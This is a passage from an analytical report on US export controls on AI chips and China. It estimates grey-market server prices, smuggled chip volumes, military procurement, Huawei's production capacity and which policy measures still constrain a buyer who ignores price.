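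Demand was also growing quickly. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models' share of global token usage, a measure of how much text AI models process, rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026. Three Chinese developers reported that their usage had grown as much as six- or sevenfold since December. The March prosecution reduced supply while demand was surging, and nobody published the number of servers sold before and after, so the price series can't be used to estimate how strongly Chinese buyers react to price.

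### Asking prices and actual sales

Nobody has authenticated the sellers' quotes, and many of the people quoting have nothing to sell. Caijing followed a trader who spent two months looking for B300 servers and never completed a deal. One evening he joined forty or fifty people outside a Shenzhen hotel where a server owner was supposedly staying, and everyone he asked was another middleman. Many middlemen can probably quote prices for the same server. The closest he came to a purchase was with a seller who would sell him one server from stock only if he also ordered eight for later delivery. A quote can leave out part of the cost, since a buyer who wants one server may have to commit to nine.

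Reports conflict about how many servers are available. Resellers in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that the B300 had been out of stock for some time and that buyers who wanted something immediately had to take an H200, an H100 or an A100. But Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after Washington restricted remote access to chips in November. Ferreira writes that buyers can find restricted chips in Shenzhen just by asking the right person. These reports could all be true if some of the advertised servers were outside mainland China or if several brokers were offering the same ones.

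Rents give a rough check on whether a $3 million price is plausible. In late November a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States. Eight of them, rented out continuously, would bring in about $42,000 a month before electricity costs, enough to earn back $550,000 in 13 months or $3 million in almost six years. In April, when the server cost 7 million yuan in China, the highest rent Reuters heard of was 190,000 yuan a month, so the purchase price equalled about 37 months of rent.

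Rents in China have probably risen a lot since then. The Financial Times found in June that they matched or exceeded American rates, after plentiful smuggled chips had kept them lower. They rose nearly another 10% in the second half of November, while American rents fell. Even so, Chinese rents would have to be several times the American rate to repay $3 million before the chips became obsolete. Anyone who pays that much must expect rents to keep rising or need the machine for something other than rental income. Few servers may also have sold at the highest quoted prices.

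Commercial buyers do respond to price. Reuters' sources said that some companies could no longer afford to buy and were looking for rentals instead.

### How many chips arrived

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the computing power in the country. The estimate excludes chips in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely, a practice that was generally lawful at the time.

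Epoch AI blended two methods to make the estimate. The first starts with public allegations about chips leaving lawful channels, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Almost nine tenths of those come from two cases. The alleged Supermicro scheme accounts for about 141,000. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported about 50,000 more chips (about 111,000 H100-equivalents) than Nvidia found when it checked the company's sites. Epoch AI discounts the total because missing chips may have gone somewhere other than China and courts have yet to test most of the allegations. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggled chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

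The second method starts from the sellers in China. Reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 vendors. Epoch AI multiplies a range of vendor numbers by a range of chips per vendor, then adds a share for chips that never pass through a middleman. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, but it is very sensitive to the number of chips per vendor, where the top of the range is almost sixty times the bottom. A few large wholesalers could account for most of the trade, and a reporter who met only small dealers would miss them.

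The two results are close, but this is weaker support than it seems because both sets of evidence include some of the same deals and depend on what a small group of journalists and prosecutors could find.

CNAS had already used the vendor method to estimate a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI borrowed several of CNAS's assumptions, and ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

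| Estimate | Year | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch AI's computing power estimates are higher mainly because it assumes a larger share of the smuggled chips were recent models. For 2025 it assumes about half were Blackwells, partly because Financial Times reporters found these were the most widely available chips on the black market that summer.

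If these estimates are roughly right, the controls did little in 2025 to stop buyers with money. Several hundred thousand chips reached China, and at the end of the year a B300 server cost perhaps 15% to 40% more there than in the United States. Epoch AI lists one deal in which about 2,000 chips, worth some $50 million at the maker's price, sold for $103 million, a premium of 106%. In another, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a premium of 28%. Epoch AI thinks resale prices in general were up to twice the maker's.

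In 2026 the premium rose to several hundred per cent, and nobody has yet published an estimate of how many chips reached China. Empty stocks and the tripling of A100 prices suggest that supply became much tighter, but the record price alone does not prove that fewer chips arrived than in 2025, because buyers also wanted many more.

For an army, the size of the market matters as much as the price. A cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s, enough for one frontier model, would have taken a fifth of the computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that a B200, another Blackwell chip, counts as about two and a half H100s. If the same holds for the B300, the cluster needs 40,000 chips, or 5,000 servers. At $3 million each, the servers would cost $15 billion, or about 5% of China's military spending in 2024. Beijing could certainly afford that, but the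 trader in Caijing's article had heard of at most a thousand servers in Shenzhen, and that was a rumour. An army that tried to buy 5,000 would push the price well above $3 million and might still not get them.

### Who buys them

Most of the known buyers are commercial firms. Reuters attributes the demand for B300 servers to Chinese technology companies, many of which avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their books because they fear American sanctions. One of the largest deals on Epoch AI's list was a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances. A vendor told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time.

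This impression comes from interviews and individual cases, because none of the estimates breaks down the chips by buyer. A chip's owner may also not be its user, since a company can rent its servers to a defence laboratory.

The best evidence about China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), comes from their own tenders. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, covers more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of the records name particular AI chips. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 (a weaker version of the A100 for China) in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Chips kept appearing in the records after Washington had banned them.

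The buyers include operational units as well as academies. In January 2024, a Beijing division of the military's cyber force sought four A100 servers that could run a password-cracking program, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Units that simulate nuclear explosions or plan war games also looked for Nvidia chips.

Tenders and awards show that military units wanted chips and that suppliers promised them. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that the records do not indicate whether restricted items ever reached the military. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen study, told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. Tenders cannot prove that, but the broad claim is probably right. Chinese public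 bodies must check that a supplier can deliver before they announce a winner, and military units probably would not have kept requesting the same chips for years if none had ever arrived.

Some tenders failed. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a research institute of the cyber force, had trouble completing purchases after the export controls of 2022 and 2023 and had to readvertise some of them in another form. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, reports shortages as well as friction, and says the military lowered some of its technical requirements and took about a year to adapt. The institute still wanted the chips, so the obstacle may have been supply, but a tender can also fail because its budget is below what sellers will accept.

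The amounts are small. If each of the 540 records had been for one eight-chip server, and every server had arrived, the armed forces would have received about 4,300 chips, less than 1% of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China through 2025. Some orders were much larger than one server. The National University of Defense Technology, on an American trade blacklist since 2015, awarded a contract for 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a computing cluster with 474 nodes (linked servers). With eight chips per node, the cluster would have about 3,800 chips. But each node cost only 835,000 yuan ($116,000), which is cheap for a server with eight modern AI chips, so the nodes probably held fewer or older ones.

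Nvidia argues that these quantities are too small to matter. Its spokesman told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more and that the Chinese military has plenty of domestic chips. The company spoke to The Wire China of "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". That figure is too low unless nearly all the tenders failed. The comparison with 100,000 chips is fair for training a frontier model, but cracking passwords or running a trained model takes far fewer.

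### What a military university paid

Tenders rarely contain enough detail to work out the price of a chip, but records of some recent university purchases do. For the November 2026 Reuters investigation *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. The main buyer is Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, one of seven elite Chinese universities that focus on defence. It researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and the United States has restricted sales to it since 2001.

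In October 2026 its management school bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, or 437,350 yuan (about $61,500) each. C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, found in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11,942,350 yuan between July 2025 and mid-January 2026.

| Buyer | Date | Purchase | Price per chip |
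|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | October 2026 | Two H200s | 437,350 yuan ($61,500) |
| Shenzhen University | September 2026 | Three H100s | 256,600 yuan ($36,100) |
| Wuhan University of Technology | June 2026 | Server with one H100 | 355,000 yuan ($49,900) |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 2026 | Four A100s | 86,000 yuan ($12,100) |
| Universities and institutes in C4ADS's study | July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 chips of several types | 213,000 yuan ($30,000) on average |

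These are ordinary grey-market prices. In Epoch AI's list of cases, H100s cost $25,000 to $37,500 each at the maker's price. Northwestern Polytechnical paid roughly 65% to 145% more than that for each H200, which has the same raw speed and more memory. H200 server prices tripled in the year to October, so if they started near the maker's price, the market rate that month was at least $75,000 a chip. The university may have paid less because it bought two chips and not a complete server. Its premium was far below the one on B300 servers, which cost about 2.1 million yuan per chip that month, almost five times what the university paid for each H200. Even if a B300 does the work of two and a half H200s, the H200 cost about half as much for the same computing power.

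The university rented far more chips than it bought. In January its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts for servers with eight H200s each, at 441,700 and 441,000 yuan. Seven months is about 5,100 hours. If each contract covered one server:

441,700 yuan ÷ (8 chips × 5,110 hours) = 10.8 yuan, or about $1.50, per chip-hour

That is at the bottom of the $1.50 to $3.00 range that Denain and Wu used for the H800, a slightly weaker chip. The school would have paid no premium, which fits the Financial Times' finding that smuggled supply once kept rents in China below American ones. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $170 million, if anyone in China had enough chips to rent out. The rented servers could have been outside China, as the records contain little information about their location.

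The management school bought two chips and the cybersecurity school rented sixteen, as departments with limited budgets would. Buying an H200 in October cost as much as renting one for more than four and a half years at the January rate, so a cost-conscious buyer would have preferred to rent for most projects. In April another of the university's institutes spent 375,000 yuan on access to at least 24 A100s for engineering simulations. The purchase and the three contracts with known values total about 2.1 million yuan ($300,000), less than an eighth of the November price of one B300 server.

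Other purchases by military-linked buyers are about as small. Beihang University, another of the seven, bought a workstation with four A100s in the spring of 2026, according to Baptista. The PLA Air Force Medical University issued a tender for eight H200s to train a language model for medical and biosurveillance research, according to an earlier Reuters review. A state research institute in Guangdong bought ten H100s in April 2024, according to Exovera's *China's Procurement of Restricted Nvidia AI Chips*.

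The Joint Logistics Support Force, which supplies the whole military, made a larger commitment, awarding a commercial provider a 20 million yuan framework contract for computing time. At Northwestern Polytechnical's rate, that would buy about 1.9 million chip-hours, compared with the roughly 112 million that the 10²⁶ FLOP run would need.

### What the tenders leave out

The record so far gives no sign that military-linked buyers in China will pay whatever it takes to get computing power. They have bought small numbers of older chips at or near the market rate, and they have often rented. However, the record would probably look the same if they had kept expensive purchases secret.

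Some of the buying is hidden. The Wire China, in *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, explains that official data sometimes conceal the buyer's name, and that these buyers are generally sensitive, state-controlled organisations. C4ADS (2026) says its findings almost certainly understate the number of chips, because it examined about six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents. Large contracts often bundle chips with other equipment. Frequent small orders can also add up. WireScreen (2026) found that one leading Chinese AI research institution made 54 purchases involving advanced AI hardware in seven months.

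The records also end too early to show how militaries reacted to the highest prices. WireScreen's study stops in 2025, a few months after the B300 went on sale and before its price doubled, so it would not include a military unit that paid 17 million yuan for one in October 2026. Records of university purchases continue into the autumn, but a management school's spending is weak evidence of what a missile programme would pay.

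Secret buyers face the same chip shortage as everyone else, though. Epoch AI's estimate is meant to cover all smuggled chips, so it should include those in any hidden military cluster. A cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would have used about 15% of the median estimate through 2025, or a third of the low estimate. Its buyers would have competed for those chips with some of the richest technology companies in China. That makes a cluster of this size less likely but does not rule it out, because Epoch AI does not identify the final users of the chips in its two largest cases.

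## Can a state spend its way to its own chips?

A government that can't buy enough foreign chips can pay for factories of its own. China is the best test of this approach because no other country under export controls has spent nearly as much public money on chips. Its supply of domestic AI chips is growing, but they cost several times as much as Nvidia's for the same computing power, and Chinese companies want far more of them than the factories can make.

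### Four steps to a chip

Making an AI chip takes four main steps. Engineers design it, a factory called a foundry prints the design onto silicon discs known as wafers, a memory maker supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging plant joins the processors and the memory into one unit.

China is fairly good at chip design. Its leading AI chips are the Ascend series from Huawei, a telecoms company with a large staff of chip engineers, but their software is much weaker than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a run, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Huawei is also trying to replace the American software that chip designers use. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as starting almost from scratch.

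Fabrication is a bigger problem. Foundries print circuits with light, and shorter wavelengths make finer patterns. The most advanced foundries use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. SMIC, China's main foundry, uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints a single layer in several passes. Each pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that makes Nvidia's newest chips.

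China has started to make its own DUV machines. According to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, the first were due at SMIC and two other chip makers this year. ASML's shares fell by more than 7% in a day on the news. A month before the article, the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production only in the mid-2030s. That forecast could still be right, because James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

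Epoch AI thinks high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the tightest constraint on Huawei. HBM consists of stacked memory chips, and without it a fast processor sits idle waiting for data. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

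Packaging is China's strongest step in chipmaking because foreign chip companies have outsourced this work to Chinese firms for decades. The export controls also don't cover most of the tools for the newest packaging methods.

### What the state has spent

China's central government funds the chip industry mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, often called the Big Fund, which buys stakes in chip companies. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or roughly $97 billion in total. Local governments, state banks and tax breaks add much more, and nobody has a reliable total. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Beijing was considering a further 200 billion to 500 billion yuan of support.

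The Big Fund's $97 billion, spread over more than a decade, equals about 31% of China's military spending in 2024. TSMC's capital spending is close to $56 billion in a single year, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. At least through this fund, China has not yet outspent its main competitor, as a buyer that ignores price might.

Some of the money was wasted. A company in Wuhan planned to spend 128 billion yuan on an advanced foundry and hired a former TSMC executive to run it, but the project collapsed without producing a chip. In 2022, Chinese investigators opened corruption cases against several of the Big Fund's managers.

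Beijing publishes no budget for its effort to build an EUV machine. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on research over 17 years to develop its own. China could easily afford that, but doing it quickly would be harder. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. Officials wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The prototype had made none by August 2026, according to James. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to chips that customers could buy. China should need less time because it is copying a machine known to work, but it will probably still need several years.

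A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source in October 2026 and hopes to sell it in three to five years. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) identifies power and long-term stability as the main problems. Commercial machines use about 250 watts or more, compared with 15 watts for the new source. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China will have a viable machine within a decade. Two South Korean professors suggested that such announcements may serve to attract funding or to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

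### What a home-made chip costs

SMIC pays a large penalty for working without EUV. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) relays industry sources who said SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's, with a third of the yield. (The industry labels each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work.) If both figures are right, each working processor costs 4.5 times as much:

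1.5 ÷ ⅓ = 4.5

The sources are anonymous, but another estimate supports the same conclusion. LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* quotes a consultant who estimated the yields on three Huawei chips at 25% to 46% for SMIC's 7 nm process and 15% to 36% for its 5 nm process.

Yield falls quickly as processors get bigger, because a larger one is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres, assuming that 70% of them work. For a processor of another size made on the same line:

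yield = 0.70^(area ÷ 137)

That gives about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre processors in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre processors in its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the newer processors smaller.

The cost multiple of 4.5 applies to only a small part of what the buyer pays. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, modelled the 2020 price of a 5 nm wafer at $16,988. Such a wafer has room for about 143 processors of 400 square millimetres, and an Ascend 950 contains two. If TSMC's yield is 75% and SMIC's is 25%, the pair costs about $320 from TSMC and $1,430 from SMIC. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT, the version with faster memory, sells for around $20,000. The extra cost of making its processors in China would then be less than 6% of the price. Wafer prices have probably changed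 since 2020, but even if they doubled, the extra cost would be only about 11% of the price.

The buyer loses far more because the finished chip is weak. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 outside China and performs up to 13.5 quadrillion low-precision operations a second (13.5 petaflops). The 950DT performs 2. Huawei's customers therefore pay about 3.4 times as much for the same arithmetic:

($20,000 ÷ 2) ÷ ($40,000 ÷ 13.5) = 3.4

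The two chips are level on memory speed per dollar, which often matters more for running a model than for training one.

Chinese buyers can't get a B300 for $40,000, however. In late November, a server of eight cost $3 million on the grey market, which is $375,000 per chip, or nearly $28,000 per petaflop. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing a tight supply of components. Even if the $20,000 price doesn't include that increase, an Ascend would cost $16,000 per petaflop, little more than half the smuggled price. Huawei can charge this much partly because smuggled B300s have become so expensive.

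The final buyer does not always bear the extra cost. SMIC's profit fell to below $1 billion in 2023, and it expected its gross margin to drop to around 10% the next quarter, according to Wccftech's *SMIC’s 5nm Chip Prices Could Be Up To 50 Percent More Expensive*. TSMC's margin is usually above 50%. Weak demand for SMIC's older products also hurt it that year, so the fall is only limited evidence of what it costs SMIC to make advanced chips. Few private companies would keep expanding at such margins, but SMIC's largest shareholders are state-owned.

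### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's advanced chip production in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Kessler, the American export control official, said in mid-2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) assumed 400,000 in its median case and 800,000 in its high case. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

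| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | At most 200,000 | – |
| CFR, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| CFR, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | – |
| Huawei's aim, reported by CEPA | – | 600,000 (910C only) |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as Chinese production. Despite the controls, Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million processors from TSMC, including some $500 million worth of wafers ordered through another company. Investigators who took apart a 910C found TSMC processors and South Korean memory. Much of Huawei's 2025 output was therefore assembled from foreign parts. Kessler also had a reason to give a low number, since it made the controls look effective.

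The 2026 figures show more clearly what China can make alone. Epoch AI calculates its figure of 1.5 million from the memory available for each type of chip.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 345,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
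| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

About 44% of this computing power depends on foreign memory. Most of the rest is in the 950PR, which Huawei designed for a stage of running models that doesn't need fast memory. Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's share is less than 4%. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate speculative, but even at the top of its range, Huawei's share is only 6%.

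SMIC's factories are probably not the limit at the moment. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that their capacity for 7 nm and better was 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Ascends need at most 20,000. Other customers want that capacity too. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but it faces the same shortage of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

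For a military buyer, 4% of Nvidia's output is still a lot. A cluster equal to 100,000 H100s, enough for one frontier model, would take about a ninth of Huawei's 2026 production on paper. It would take more in practice, because DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C does about 60% of the work of an H100, according to CFR. The cluster would therefore need about 167,000 of them, or two fifths of this year's supply. The Chinese state could order Huawei to serve the army first. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for some years, but to use Chinese ones when they have to, at an extra cost that would matter least to an army that ignores price.

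Even so, the Chinese army is still looking for Nvidia's chips. A US congressional commission reported in November that the army was seeking them for AI-enabled weapons and that Chinese processors still trailed American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). The army may want them because its units have software that runs only on Nvidia hardware, or because Huawei has too few chips to spare.

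### Moving the 2027 budgets

Commercial buyers are about to spend much more on Chinese chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 but may now move up to half its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. The immediate cause was the November 2026 American rule restricting Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in other countries, which many had relied on to train their models.

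Half of Tencent's planned sum would buy 65,000 to 105,000 950DTs, depending on whether each costs $32,000 or $20,000. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000, half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The companies' sources told Reuters that domestic production can't keep up. TSMC had also suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers, because the new rules closed a route that let them use its factories without individual licences.

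Three sources expect Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment to slow, and one expects Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. These companies are among the richest in China and want more computing power than before. If paying more could quickly get them more chips, their spending would probably rise. Tencent president Martin Lau said of the November rule, "It sets everyone back in China."

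### Building upwards

Huawei's longer-term plan for getting round its lack of EUV is LogicFolding, a method it announced in May 2026 that splits a processor into two or more layers and stacks them to fit more transistors into the same package area. Huawei claims this will match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 (Stan 2026, *Huawei's 'chip queen' unveils Tau Scaling Law*). It also claims that the first product, the Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor, has 55% higher density than the same process gives without stacking (Li 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*).

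Stacking large AI processors is much harder than stacking phone processors. If 70% of phone processors work, about half of two-layer stacks will have two working layers (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49). At the same defect rate, only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre processors would work, and only one or two stacks in a hundred. Testing the layers before joining them avoids some of this loss, but stacks of this size also give off far more heat. Huawei doesn't plan to use stacking in an Ascend processor until 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack processors made on a 1.6 nm process in 2028, so Huawei would still be behind even if everything went to plan.

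In September 2026, Huawei said the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, would arrive nine months early, but it also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### Do the controls speed China up?

Some critics think export controls help China become self-sufficient in chips. Before the controls, Chinese technology companies bought Nvidia's chips because they were better, which left Huawei with few customers to pay for its research or find the bugs in its software. Now those companies have little choice but to buy Chinese chips. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends letting Nvidia and its rival AMD sell China highly capable chips, though not their best, to weaken China's incentive to develop alternatives. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, published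 by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that China sharply increased its chip investment after the controls began, and that its decision to bar big companies from buying Nvidia chips showed confidence in Chinese ones.

The growth figures support this view. Huawei's output roughly tripled from 2024 to 2026. The third round of the Big Fund, which came after the first controls on AI chips, was as large as the first two together. Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though that is easier when Nvidia can sell so little there.

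In CFR's high case, the computing power Huawei produces each year falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei can add factories. In the median case, it falls to 1%. The best American chip was about five times as powerful as the best Chinese one in 2025, and CFR expects it to be 17 times as powerful by the end of 2027. Even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by then, it would still produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

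People on both sides have interests in the answer. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who said China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, was trying to sell chips there. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* includes a rebuttal by Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, when the government imposed the controls. CFR was arguing against the sale of the H200, but its production numbers have held up well. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 falls between its two cases.

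Both sides' figures can be right, because Chinese output can triple while the gap widens. The two sides are also partly talking about different controls. Critics point out that a ban on selling finished chips gives Huawei customers. A ban on selling EUV machines and HBM limits how many chips Huawei can make for those customers, and accounts for most of the shortfall that CFR and Epoch AI describe. Someone could accept the critics' argument about chips and still want to keep the controls on tools and memory.

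There is stronger evidence that China is pushing to make its own chips than that bans on finished chips caused the push. The Big Fund began eight years before the controls of October 2022, and when Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing held up the imports itself. It was willing to guarantee Huawei a market even when Washington was not blocking those sales. Beijing might have been less eager if Washington had never cut off supplies, but nobody can observe what would have happened. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that controls can slow and disrupt Chinese efforts but not stop them.

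How much the gap matters depends on what the state wants. CSIS argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that China needs enough computing power in one place to match the leading American training runs, and that national totals matter less. It estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. That would be plenty for a few large clusters if the government concentrated the chips. Concentrating chips would not help for long, because CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of them by 2030.

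In Epoch AI's most optimistic calculation, China's memory makers expand their HBM capacity 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei could then make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia is making this year. Within a few years, a state could probably get a fixed amount of computing power this way, just as Pakistan's own centrifuges eventually produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb, but it could not match the United States.

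Smuggling more memory would be faster. If Huawei obtained ten times as much foreign HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers could supply, its output would rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 11 million. The memory would cost over $40 billion, about 13% of China's military spending in 2024. Beijing could pay that, but Epoch AI considers a flow that large implausible.

The next two years should help settle the dispute. With the stockpile of foreign memory gone, Huawei's production in 2027 will depend on memory from CXMT and smugglers. Epoch AI's model, which includes only Chinese HBM, projects about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, so an output of several million would mean it had underestimated either Chinese HBM production or smuggling. Inspecting the memory inside the chips would show which. If Chinese developers kept choosing Ascends while both governments let them buy Nvidia's chips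 freely, that would be strong evidence that the controls had created a lasting competitor. A quick return to Nvidia would suggest that Huawei's customers had bought Ascends because they couldn't get Nvidia's chips.

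## Which measures still bind a buyer who ignores price?

Raising the price of chips does little to a government that ignores price. To constrain such a buyer, a measure must limit how many chips there are or who may have them, or reduce how many the government wants. Several measures that limit chips took effect, or came close to it, in late 2026. Nearly all of them are American and aimed at China.

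### Limits at the factories

ASML can't sell China an EUV chipmaking machine at any price, because the Dutch government doesn't allow it. Smuggling one would be very hard, since it weighs about 180 tonnes and the buyer needs ASML's engineers to install and maintain it. Chips are easier to smuggle. They are small and work as soon as someone plugs them into a server. Export limits therefore work best on the machines, which only a few companies make. High-bandwidth memory is also easier to move than the machines, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei is already using some smuggled memory.

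Congress may soon go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and its Japanese counterpart Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing with a requirement that companies get American permission. Servicing matters because SMIC depends on older ASML machines already in China, and money is of limited use if nobody may supply spare parts.

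An American rule of November 2026 also makes it harder to order chips from foreign factories under a false description. Foundries already had to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule removes some of the ways they could do so, depending on where the chip's designer is based. Huawei had obtained some of its processors from TSMC through another company's order.

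These limits restrain a country more than they restrain its army, because they reduce the total number of chips but the government can still decide who gets them. Huawei already makes enough chips for a frontier cluster, and Beijing could give them to the army and make Tencent wait. Limits on chip production make it hard for a state to have many frontier clusters at once, but they probably wouldn't stop a single programme that the state prioritised.

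Export controls on chipmaking equipment are also costly for the companies that make it. ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China. The controls give China more reason to build its own machines, though that will take years.

The third bill in the group, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Commerce Department already refuses to license Blackwells, so the bill would mainly change who can reverse that policy. A limit that depends on the president can be lifted for money, as when President Trump allowed H200 sales in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

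### Tracking chips

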